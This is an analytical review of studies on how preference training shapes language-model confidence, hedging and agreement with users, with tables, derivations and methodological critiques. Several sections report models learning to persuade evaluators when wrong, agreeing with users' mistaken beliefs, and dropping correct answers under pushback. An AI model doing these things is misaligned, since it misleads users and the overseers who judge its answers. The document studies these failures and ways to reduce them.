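Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how people respond to hedges. They showed 25 participants difficult questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it opened with a phrase like "I'm certain", and about as often when it was a plain statement. When it opened with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

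Looking up a doubtful answer is sensible, but this habit may explain why a rater choosing the more helpful of two answers might pick the one without hedges, which seems to need less checking. Zhou and colleagues examined preference data and found that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty but did not favour expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Training on labels like these would push a model to drop words like "probably", but not to add phrases like "I'm certain".

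A preference label also leaves out harm that appears later, because the rater is comparing two answers to a single question. In another experiment, participants answered 50 questions with feedback after each, and earned points for relying on the model when it was right. For one group, the model expressed certainty about five wrong answers among the first 20 questions. That group still scored lower on the last 30 questions, even though the model's wording was a reliable guide again.

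The language of the labels may matter too. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found that bilingual participants were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than its English translation. Hedges are routine in Japanese. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to mark its confidence, 59% of its Japanese markers were weak. A reward model that learned from English labels to penalise hedges might therefore penalise ordinary Japanese politeness.

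Raters also respond to persuasion more broadly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. As a check, the researchers also trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers to questions and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, training had improved the answers but not the explanations, and evaluators who found an explanation unconvincing tended to mark themselves as unsure. Approval evidently depends heavily on how well a model argues. Because good argument involves more than an assertive tone, this is only indirect evidence about how raters respond to hedges.

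### What reward models reward

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models score answers higher when they state high confidence. They took answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and made two copies of each. One copy ended with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and the other with a low one (0 to 3). An added instruction explained the scale. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether raters had chosen or rejected the answer. Tulu 2 DPO showed the same bias in its implicit reward.

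Reward models can hardly have learned this directly from the labels, since Leng and colleagues note that the preference data used to train them generally doesn't contain numerical confidence scores. The models must have extrapolated from something else, perhaps a dislike of hedges or the habit of giving good work high marks. Asking raters to be fairer about confidence scores would not have fixed the problem, because they rarely saw any.

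In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how hedging affects the scores that five public reward models give to answers. They used questions with known answers from four datasets, and presented each answer either directly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In the table, accuracy is how often a reward model scores the right answer above a wrong answer stated directly.

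| Reward model | Pairs in which a hedged wrong answer beat the same answer without the hedge, by dataset | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 |

When both answers are wrong, the hedged one is better because it warns the reader, but all five reward models favoured the direct version overall. Hedging the right answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Accuracy fell least for DeBERTa, an older model that was already near chance. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy fell to about 46%, so it scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one more often than not.

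The hedge adds seven words, and the newer reward models in this study penalised padding, which could explain part of the result. Length can't explain all of it, because DeBERTa strongly favoured long answers and still scored the direct wrong answers higher. A more serious limitation is that Fein and colleagues tested only one hedge, and a rather emphatic one. A single "probably" might lower the score much less.

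The highest figure in the table, 63%, comes from AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options. When the reward model had ranked the right answer first, it scored the direct version of that answer above the hedged one 84.6% of the time, compared with 23.5% when it had not. That is much what one would want, but on school mathematics the same model favoured the direct version over 99% of the time in both cases, so a test on one kind of question could be misleading.

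Reward models, like the raters, seem to be biased mainly against doubt. One tested by Zhou and colleagues scored plain answers at 4.03, answers expressing certainty at 0.82 and hedged answers at −1.86. Leng's team compared high stated confidence with low, but not with a plain answer, so their result doesn't contradict this.

### When optimisation amplifies a feature

A bias in the reward model affects users only if training passes it on to the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for this. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and normalises. Let g be any feature of an answer, for example 1 if the wording is assertive and 0 if it is hedged. Its average under the best policy is

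$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{ref}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{ref}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

Subtracting the feature's average under the reference model gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{ref}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{ref}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{ref}[g] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}_{ref}(g, r)$$

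As β falls, a feature's average therefore rises in proportion to its covariance with the reward, at least at first. (The paper defines β the other way up, so that a larger β permits larger changes.)

If a share p of the reference model's answers have a feature and the rest lack it, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between answers with and without it. In the church example, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.097. At β = 1, the approximation predicts that the assertive share will rise by 9.7 points, and the exact rise is 10. At β = 0.2, it predicts 49 points, and the exact rise is 43.5. At β = 0.1, it predicts 97 points, which is impossible from a starting share of 40%.

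In the formula, the labels determine the reward difference, the reference model determines p, and β determines the multiplier. If the reference is reset each round and the reward doesn't change, 1/β becomes k/β after k rounds. The choice between DPO and RLHF doesn't appear in the formula because both have the same best policy. If p is close to 0 or 1, the first-order effect is small no matter how biased the reward is, because the reference model rarely produces the alternative.

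Strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are hedged, each with a reward of 1. The other half are assertive, and most of these get 0, but one in ten includes a convincing made-up detail and gets 3. The assertive answers have an average reward of only 0.3, so light optimisation, at β = 2, reduces their share from 50% to 45%. Stronger optimisation, at β = 0.5, raises it to 85%, because the few assertive answers with a reward of 3 become most of the model's output. A developer who tested only light optimisation would conclude that this reward encourages hedging.

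The condition also doesn't require anyone to prefer assertive wording. Suppose the reference model is right half the time, and is assertive in 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, regardless of wording. At β = 0.5, the share of right answers rises from 50% to 88%, and the assertive share rises from 55% to 74%. Among assertive answers, 95% are now right, up from 73%. The model sounds more confident because it is right more often, so there is no reason to reverse the change. A rise in assertive wording is evidence of biased labels only if accuracy hasn't risen enough to explain it.

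### Agreement with the user

Shapira and colleagues applied the condition to *sycophancy*, here meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. The feature g is 1 if an answer endorses the mistake and 0 if it corrects it. Rewarding agreement discourages a model from standing by its answer when a user disagrees, though the model can still sound completely sure of the answer it switches to.

In one experiment, researchers took factual questions and added a mistaken hint from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward. This happened slightly more often with challenges than with hints.

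When the researchers drew more answers from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward, answers endorsing a mistake became more common on prompts where the reward was higher for endorsement, and less common on the others. Most prompts were in the second group, so selecting by reward reduced endorsement more often than it increased it. A PPO-trained version of the model was still more sycophantic overall than the SFT version.

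Fein and colleagues found something similar with a stricter test. They kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured that answer on 24% to 63% of the questions.

Shapira's team traced the reward difference back to the labels by looking at pairs with one endorsing answer and one correcting answer. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, endorsing answers get a higher average reward exactly when the average *log-odds* of raters choosing them are positive. A simple majority is not enough. Suppose raters choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where endorsing is dangerously wrong. The log-odds are 0.405 in each of the first nine and −4.595 in the last, for an average of −0.095. The correcting answers would get the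 higher average reward, although the endorsing answers win 54% of all comparisons.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, labels should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively agreeable. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's account among reports that attribute the problem to too much weight on short-term preference signals. This explanation fits their mechanism, and it would also fit the conjecture if the signals came from the users who had written the prompts. But outsiders can't use the case to confirm either one, because they have neither the reward scores nor the earlier model's answers needed to calculate a covariance. The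 case is also weak evidence on whether preference training removes hedges, because it concerns agreement.

### Labels that favour caution

The formulas apply equally when raters prefer hedging. If 60% of raters preferred the hedged answer about the church, the best policy at β = 0.1 would be assertive about 1% of the time, down from 40%.

InstructGPT still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions after RLHF, and the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured vague answers. A vague answer mainly commits to less, and it can still sound assertive. For example, "Several generations of builders shaped the church" contains no hedge but gives no date. A reward model could therefore favour both answers that sound sure and answers that avoid the question, for different prompts or even for the same one.

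A reward model's preferences can also change quickly with new labels. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models with a strong bias against hedges, and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which they had labelled the harmful answer as better. Across 799 test pairs covering eight kinds of advice, the model favoured the harmful answer in none before this training and in 87.6% afterwards. When they instead labelled the more polite of two sound answers as better, the figure after training was 9.5%, so most of the change came from what the labels favoured rather than from the extra training itself.

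They matched their answers for hedging, so the experiment doesn't show that 1,000 labels could reverse a bias against doubt, though it makes that seem plausible. But if raters always preferred hedged answers, the model would learn the opposite bias and write that the capital of Australia is probably Canberra. To teach a model when to hedge, raters have to prefer doubt when the answer is likely to be wrong and plain statements when it is likely to be right, which they can't do for facts they haven't checked.

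## How confidence changes after preference training

Biased labels and reward models give reason to expect overconfident policies. Measurements of token confidence mostly match this expectation, but token confidence starts rising before any training on comparisons and keeps rising in a later stage that uses no raters.

Post-trained models are *sharper* than their base models, meaning that they put more of their probability on a single answer, according to work by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI (2023) cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) credits Tian and colleagues (2023) with showing that RLHF causes systematic overconfidence.

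A developer could easily correct uniform sharpening by dividing the model's raw scores by a *temperature* above 1 before converting them into probabilities. For example, if a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. But no single temperature can separate wrong answers from right ones if training has made them look equally certain.

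### Base models and released models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their released, instruction-tuned versions 22,267 short factual questions. They measured token confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and focused mainly on *near-certain* answers, where this mean is at least 0.95.

Each base model gave between 38 and 104 near-certain wrong answers, while each released model gave between 560 and 2,061. Two annotators checked 500 of these answers and confirmed that 98.6% were wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.097 for the base models and at least 0.262 for the released models.

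The paper is a preprint, and its tables are inconsistent. In the main table, Mistral 7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% in the base version to 41.6% in the released version. In an appendix that splits the same questions by source, it rises from about 36% to 48%. The discrepancy matters because a rise in accuracy would justify some increase in confidence. In both tables, however, the share of near-certain answers that are wrong rises, from 4% to 25% in the main table and from 1% to 15% in the appendix.

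Some of the increase in near-certain errors comes from the prompt. Released models normally receive questions inside a chat template, which marks where each turn begins. When Huang and colleagues removed the template, the released Mistral model's near-certain errors fell from 1,630 to 864, compared with 63 for the base model. Without the template, about 51% of the increase remains for Mistral, 34% for Qwen3 8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. These figures don't support their conclusion that changes to the model's weights account for most of the effect. The comparison is also inexact, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples, while the appendix shows none in the plain prompt for the released models.

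The errors are also stable. When the researchers sampled new answers to questions that a released model had got wrong with near-certainty, about 70% of the new answers repeated the same mistake. Among near-certain answers, agreement between samples was therefore barely better than guessing at detecting errors (AUROCs of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen).

### Stage by stage

To separate the effects of each training stage, Huang and colleagues also tested the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. Its answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length hardly affects the comparison.

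| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Wrong share of near-certain answers | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% | 1.94 |

First-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer. It is zero when one token is certain.

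Every stage made the model more confident, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Whether SFT or DPO contributed more depends on the measure. SFT multiplied the number of near-certain errors by about four, DPO by 2.4 and RLVR by 1.4. But DPO added the most, with 363 new near-certain errors against 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR. Entropy fell more during SFT (by 0.81) than during DPO (by 0.67).

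Raters' dislike of hedges can't fully explain why models become more confident after training, because SFT and RLVR also increase confidence and neither uses preference labels.

The near-certain answers added at each successive stage were also less reliable. Wrong answers made up 12% of the net increase at SFT, 17% at DPO and 24% at RLVR. One plausible reason is that answers to the questions with the strongest evidence become near-certain first, so those added later are more doubtful.

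The steady rise in the error rate is better evidence of overconfidence than its final level of 13%, because the 95% threshold applies to the average token. A three-token answer that only just qualifies has a total probability of 0.95³ = 0.86, so even a well-calibrated model could get 14% of such answers wrong. Most near-certain answers are presumably further above the threshold, so a well-calibrated model's overall error rate would be lower than 14%.

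Huang and colleagues report a larger increase for Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with SFT and then DPO. Near-certain errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. But the answers also got longer at each stage, from about 3 tokens in the base model to about 11 after SFT, and then to 29 for right answers and 41 for wrong ones after DPO. A full sentence can be worded in many ways, which lowers the average probability and makes a confident error look less confident. With a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model had slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

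After DPO, the average covers dozens of tokens, only a few of which name the fact in question, so it mostly measures how predictable the sentence is. Huang and colleagues offer first-token entropy as a measure unaffected by length. It fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and to 0.70 after DPO, but it doesn't solve the problem because the first token of a full sentence is often just "The". The Tülu 3 results are much better evidence.

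### The same data with different methods

Preference training can make a model overconfident even when every label is right. Suppose answer A is right for 70% of questions of a certain kind and answer B is right for the other 30%, and nothing in a question shows which answer is right. The loss for SFT on the right answers is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7, which matches how often A is right.

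Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each right answer has a different optimum. If answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B the other 30%, a policy that gives each answer at those rates earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one that always answers A earns 0.70. The policy with the highest reward is therefore certain of A, even though A is wrong 30% of the time.

DPO can do the same at a low β. If 70% of the labels favour A over B and the reference model gives them equal probability, the best policy's log-odds for A are ln(0.7/0.3)/β. At β = 1, A has a probability of exactly 70%. At β = 0.05, A is more than 20 million times as likely as B. The probability then shows which answer the policy favours but no longer reflects how strong the evidence is.

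Xie and colleagues make a similar argument. To test it, they trained Qwen3 4B with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same questions, for 1,600 steps each. On four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other allowed labels. On three free-answer tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The figures are averages over all seven tasks.

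| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT gave by far the best calibration without reducing accuracy. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but both methods lowered the expected calibration error (ECE). They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence without correcting the confidence itself. Only DPO made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right, and the effect was slight.

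The main problem with this comparison is that the starting model, Qwen3 4B, had already gone through reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can repair an overconfident model, but not what DPO or GRPO would do to a well-calibrated one. The DPO pairs were also unusual because the rejected answer for mathematics and trivia was an empty string, which teaches the model that any answer beats none. On mathematics, DPO lowered AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629.

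Xie and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA answers by confidence into ten equal groups. After GRPO, the average confidence was 0.01 in a group that was right 44% of the time and 0.96 in the next group, which was right 67% of the time. Confidence jumped almost from 0 to 1 between these groups, and below the jump the model was *under*confident. The SFT model's confidence was 0.46 and 0.64 in the two corresponding groups, close to its accuracy in each.

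In the starting model, six of the ten groups had an average confidence of 1.000, although their accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. Accuracy still rose from each group to the next, so confidence differences beyond the third decimal place were informative. A temperature above 1 would probably spread these confidence values out again. The near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues found look harder to correct, but not impossible. Among near-certain answers, the models' token confidence still partly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.66 for Mistral and 0.72 for Qwen).

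Some released models are more overconfident than others. On the four classification tasks, GLM-4 9B's ECE ranged from 0.016 to 0.086, while Gemma 3 4B's ranged from 0.154 to 0.357.

In a second comparison, DPO improved calibration slightly. Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, report an average ECE of 0.112 for SFT and 0.101 for DPO in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared PPO with DPO only within ranges of confidence, and PPO had the smaller error in every range. Above 0.9, for example, PPO's error was 7.9 and DPO's was 9.2. However, the confidence scores came from a separate verifier and a judge model, not from the policy's own probabilities. The figures measure how well an outside checker could predict which answers were right, so they are weak evidence of whether the policies were overconfident.

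In the same paper, randomly flipping 30% of the preference labels raised DPO's ECE on school mathematics from 0.101 to 0.162. Accuracy on the task also fell, from 58.7% to 42.1%, which could explain the higher ECE, since confidence becomes too high if it stays the same while accuracy drops.

### Checking its own answers

A user who can't see token probabilities might ask the model to check its work. *Forward versus Backward* (Nikazad and Ramanujan, 2026) tested whether DPO affects this self-checking in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model solved school mathematics problems and judged each of its own answers as a pass or a fail. One DPO run trained it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and another trained it to prefer correct verdicts on candidate answers.

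| Model | Problems solved | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Both kinds of training, including the one meant to teach the model to find its errors, made it miss a larger share of them. On tests of 250 to 350 problems, the model flagged 40 of its 59 errors before training, and 21 of 47 and 19 of 41 after the two kinds of training. Even with so few errors, a gap of 23 points is probably not chance, but it could easily be 10 points in a larger test.

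False alarms also fell, so the models may simply have become more reluctant to fail an answer. The measure d′ separates this reluctance from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the distance between the two groups, in standard deviations, on the model's implicit scale for judging them. From the rates in the table, d′ is about 1.6 before DPO, 1.1 after training on solutions and 1.6 after training on verdicts.

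Training on verdicts therefore seems to have changed only how readily the model labels an answer "fail". Those labels also became more reliable, with 68% of the flagged answers actually wrong, up from 51% before training. Training on solutions may have weakened the model's ability to recognize wrong answers. Alternatively, because the model now solves more problems, its remaining errors may mostly be ones that are harder to notice.

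A model's internal states can contain evidence of an error that the model misses. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Mistral 7B to distinguish right from wrong answers among those the model gave with near certainty. At layer 24 of 32, the AUROC was 0.78 without DPO and 0.79 after ten epochs of it. DPO evidently hadn't erased the difference between right and wrong answers in the internal states, although the model's token confidence was a weaker signal of it.

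### Surer and still willing to give way

One might expect a model with higher token confidence to resist users who tell it that it is wrong. Yao and colleagues show why it might not. They gave 13 checkpoints from five families of models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence in which somebody suggests an answer. They measured how firmly the model held its own answer as the lead of that answer over the suggested one:

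$$\text{gap} = \ln p(\text{own answer}) - \ln p(\text{suggested answer})$$

The *push* is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and a suggested answer 20%, a gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 in log probability. A suggestion that shifts the gap by 1.5 would change the model's answer. After post-training, the same model might give the two answers 98% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. A shift of 3 would then leave its answer unchanged, despite being twice as large. Someone counting only changed answers would conclude that training had made the model less open to influence, when it had only made the model more confident in its original answer.

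Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in a prompt. Every base model moved further toward a claim when it came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source, and post-trained models ranked the sources in the same order. This kind of deference therefore can't originate in training on human approval.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped right answers more often than its base model did, including the answers it held most firmly. If the user named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as weakly held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would change its weakly held answers first. However, base models have little training in conversation, so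 some of their apparent firmness may be a tendency to repeat an answer letter already in the text.

A model can assign high probability to its answer and still change it when a user objects, because its token probabilities depend on the whole conversation. For example, it could give "1742" a probability of 0.99 before an objection and "1752" a probability of 0.95 after it. Training can reward both a definite answer before the objection and agreement after it.

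Huang and colleagues found an extreme case when they asked models to review right answers the models had given with near-certainty, and to reply "I do not know" if they had any doubt. The DPO version of Tülu 3 kept only 1.9% of its right answers, while Llama 3 8B Instruct kept 81.4%. The instruction encourages models to abandon their answers, but the Tülu model did so almost every time, even though it had been nearly certain.

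How a user phrases a view also affects how often models agree with it. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices with no right answer, such as whether to have coffee or tea. The models could answer only "Yes" or "No". In one set of wordings, they agreed 48% of the time with a neutral question ("Is coffee the better choice?"), 41% with "Coffee is the better choice, right?" and 68% with "Coffee is the better choice, maybe?" The tentative version drew more agreement than the confident one in 103 of the 106 models.

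Newer models tended to agree with the confident version less often than with the neutral question. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with it 28 points less often, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with it 4 points more often. This drop doesn't necessarily show growing independence, because it depended on the phrasing. When users said that they had already settled on an option and then asked if it was better, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 models. Whether "right?" raised or lowered agreement, and by how much, also depended on how Parikh worded the neutral question.

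Parikh then ran the questions on checkpoints from four open training pipelines. None of the base models agreed noticeably more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but all four final models did, by 10 to 28 points. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the extra agreement with a settled choice rose from 19 to 42 points during DPO. This fits the earlier finding that sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage of the smaller Olmo 3.

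Both studies find that post-training makes models more responsive to what a user seems to want, and in Tülu 3, token confidence rises over the same stages. However, agreeing with a user about coffee is different from abandoning a fact, and a "No" in this test could mean either disagreement or a refusal to choose.

### More epochs and more rounds

Huang and colleagues also tested longer DPO training. They trained Mistral 7B for ten epochs on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public data set, apparently starting from the released instruction-tuned model. Before this training, 7.25% of the model's answers were near-certain and wrong.

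| Epochs of DPO | Near-certain and wrong | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.32% | 47.6% | 0.282 |
| 8 | 10.82% | 43.8% | 0.391 |
| 10 | 9.60% | 42.9% | 0.410 |

Near-certain errors rise steadily up to the eighth epoch. The paper gives two sets of figures for the second, third and fifth epochs, but both show this rise. The first epoch added only 15 such errors in 22,267 answers, so developers who stop there would see little of this increase, at least with a model that is already overconfident.

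The later rise is consistent with DPO's loss, which keeps rewarding larger margins on pairs with a single label. But it isn't inevitable, since the gap between Qwen3 8B's two most likely tokens showed no runaway growth. The Mistral model made fewer near-certain errors at the tenth epoch than at the eighth, even though its accuracy and ECE both got worse, so counting such errors can miss a decline in calibration.

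Each preference round adds new answers and labels, unlike another epoch on the same data. The new answers should reduce the squeezing effect, but resetting the reference model each round lets a mild preference accumulate. Extra rounds could therefore affect confidence either more or less than extra epochs do.

None of these experiments measured confidence after each round of preference training, so the effect can only be illustrated with a calculation. Suppose a policy gives the church's date as 1742 with a probability of 60% and as 1752 with 40%, and its preferred date is right in 60% of such cases. The judge can't check dates and mildly favours 1742 because it is more familiar, with a reward gap of 0.405. At β = 1, with the reference reset to the latest policy before each round, the policy's confidence in 1742 rises to 69% after one round, 77% after two and 84% after three.

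The date the policy gives most often is still right only 60% of the time, so the policy was perfectly calibrated before and is now overconfident by 24 points. A judge that could look up the correct date would instead raise the policy's confidence in 1742 when that date is right and lower it when it is wrong.

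## Training methods that keep confidence tied to correctness

Most preference labels come from people or models that haven't checked the answers. Some methods still use those labels but correct the reward model or limit how far DPO shifts the model. Others train the model's confidence directly, using questions with known answers.

### Correcting the reward model

Reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, whether or not the answers are good. Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to PPO to counter this.

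*PPO-M* retrains the reward model. The developer takes ordinary preference pairs and makes two copies of each answer, one ending with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The developer then trains the reward model to give chosen answers a higher reward when they end with the high score, and rejected answers a higher reward when they end with the low score.

*PPO-C* leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It strips the confidence score from the answer, has the reward model score the rest, and compares the result with a running average of recent rewards:

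$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where r̂ is the reward for the stripped answer, r̄ the running average and s the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the average is 1.0 and an answer earns 1.5, stating 0.9 raises its reward to 1.9, while stating 0.1 lowers it to 1.1. For an answer that earns 0.5, stating 0.9 gives 0.1 and stating 0.1 gives 0.9.

Leng and colleagues tested both methods with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on six sets of questions. The table shows Llama's results on two of these sets when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

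| Training | CommonsenseQA: ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.551 |
| PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.425 | 0.544 |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.548 | 0.525 |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.399 | 0.581 |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 0.349 | 0.486 |

The third row is the best evidence that the reward model's bias reaches the policy. In that run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, and the uncorrected reward model rated the answers. Calibration was worse than with ordinary PPO on five of the six question sets. With Mistral, the effect was smaller and less consistent.

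PPO-M and PPO-C both had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO on all six sets. But their confidence was often no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures. In the Llama results without written reasoning, PPO-M raised AUROC on only three of the six sets and PPO-C on four, although Leng and colleagues describe it as consistently higher. Much of the drop in ECE may therefore come from lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike. The PPO-C model was still severely overconfident on school mathematics without written reasoning, where it solved 10% of the problems and had an ECE of 0.80.

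The design of both methods may explain why. Neither needs an answer key, which makes them easy to apply, but a chosen answer or one with an above-average reward can still be wrong. PPO-C's adjustment is also linear in the stated confidence, so stating full confidence maximizes the reward for any answer above the average, even one barely above it.

General quality changed little. Llama's score on Arena-Hard was 14.6 with PPO, 14.1 with PPO-M and 13.7 with PPO-C, while Mistral's was 10.5, 9.9 and 11.4. Leng and colleagues also adapted PPO-M's loss to DPO, and report that this lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy.

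Fein and colleagues correct the reward model without retraining it. They feed it pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge, average its internal states for each kind, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1, that represents hedging. They then remove that direction from the internal state h of every new answer before the reward model calculates its score:

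$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the reward model's last step is linear, this correction reduces the average reward difference between hedged and direct answers to zero on the examples used to define the direction. The remaining differences vary from question to question, and some reflect whether the reward model treats the answer as correct. The table shows how often Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of a right answer above the hedged version, before and after the correction.

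| Question set | Reward model had ranked the right answer first | Reward model had ranked a wrong answer first |
|---|---|---|
| PlausibleQA | 98.8% → 74.3% | 87.2% → 23.1% |
| MMLU | 99.7% → 65.4% | 98.6% → 33.7% |
| BigBench | 93.1% → 58.6% | 91.4% → 47.3% |
| School mathematics | 100% → 59.9% | 100% → 50.8% |

After the correction, the reward model mostly prefers plain wording for answers it rates as likely to be correct and hedged wording for those it rates as less likely, although it hardly makes this distinction in mathematics. Across the five reward models, hedging a right answer changed accuracy by less than four points, compared with an average loss of 22.6 points before the correction. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

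However, a reward model can be wrong without being uncertain. If it confidently scores a wrong date as correct, it would presumably still favour an answer that states the date plainly.

The correction also needs tuning when confidence is stated as a level (low, medium or high). For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the whole direction raised the correlation between the preferred level and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because the direction contained useful information about correctness. Fein and colleagues didn't study what policies learn during RLHF, so the effect of the corrected reward on a policy's confidence is unknown.

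### Limiting DPO's margin

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but its loss keeps rewarding larger margins on pairs with a single label. Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on the margin in a method called BDM-DPO:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(\min(\text{margin},\, M)\big), \qquad M = 3.8\, e^{-H/\ln |V|}$$

where H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction and |V| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once a pair's margin reaches M, the loss stops changing and the pair no longer affects training. The ceiling is lower where the reference model was less certain. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is 3.8 at zero entropy and 3.1 at an entropy of 2, and it can never fall below 1.4.

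At a margin as large as 3.8, ordinary DPO gives a pair a weight of only 0.02, so the ceiling removes a push that is weak in any single update and matters only when many updates add up. The results fit this. After one epoch on the released Mistral 7B model, BDM-DPO produced 2.4% fewer near-certain errors than ordinary DPO (1,591 versus 1,630). After eight epochs, it produced 35.3% fewer (1,559 versus 2,409). Accuracy stayed at 47.6% with the ceiling but fell to 43.8% without it.

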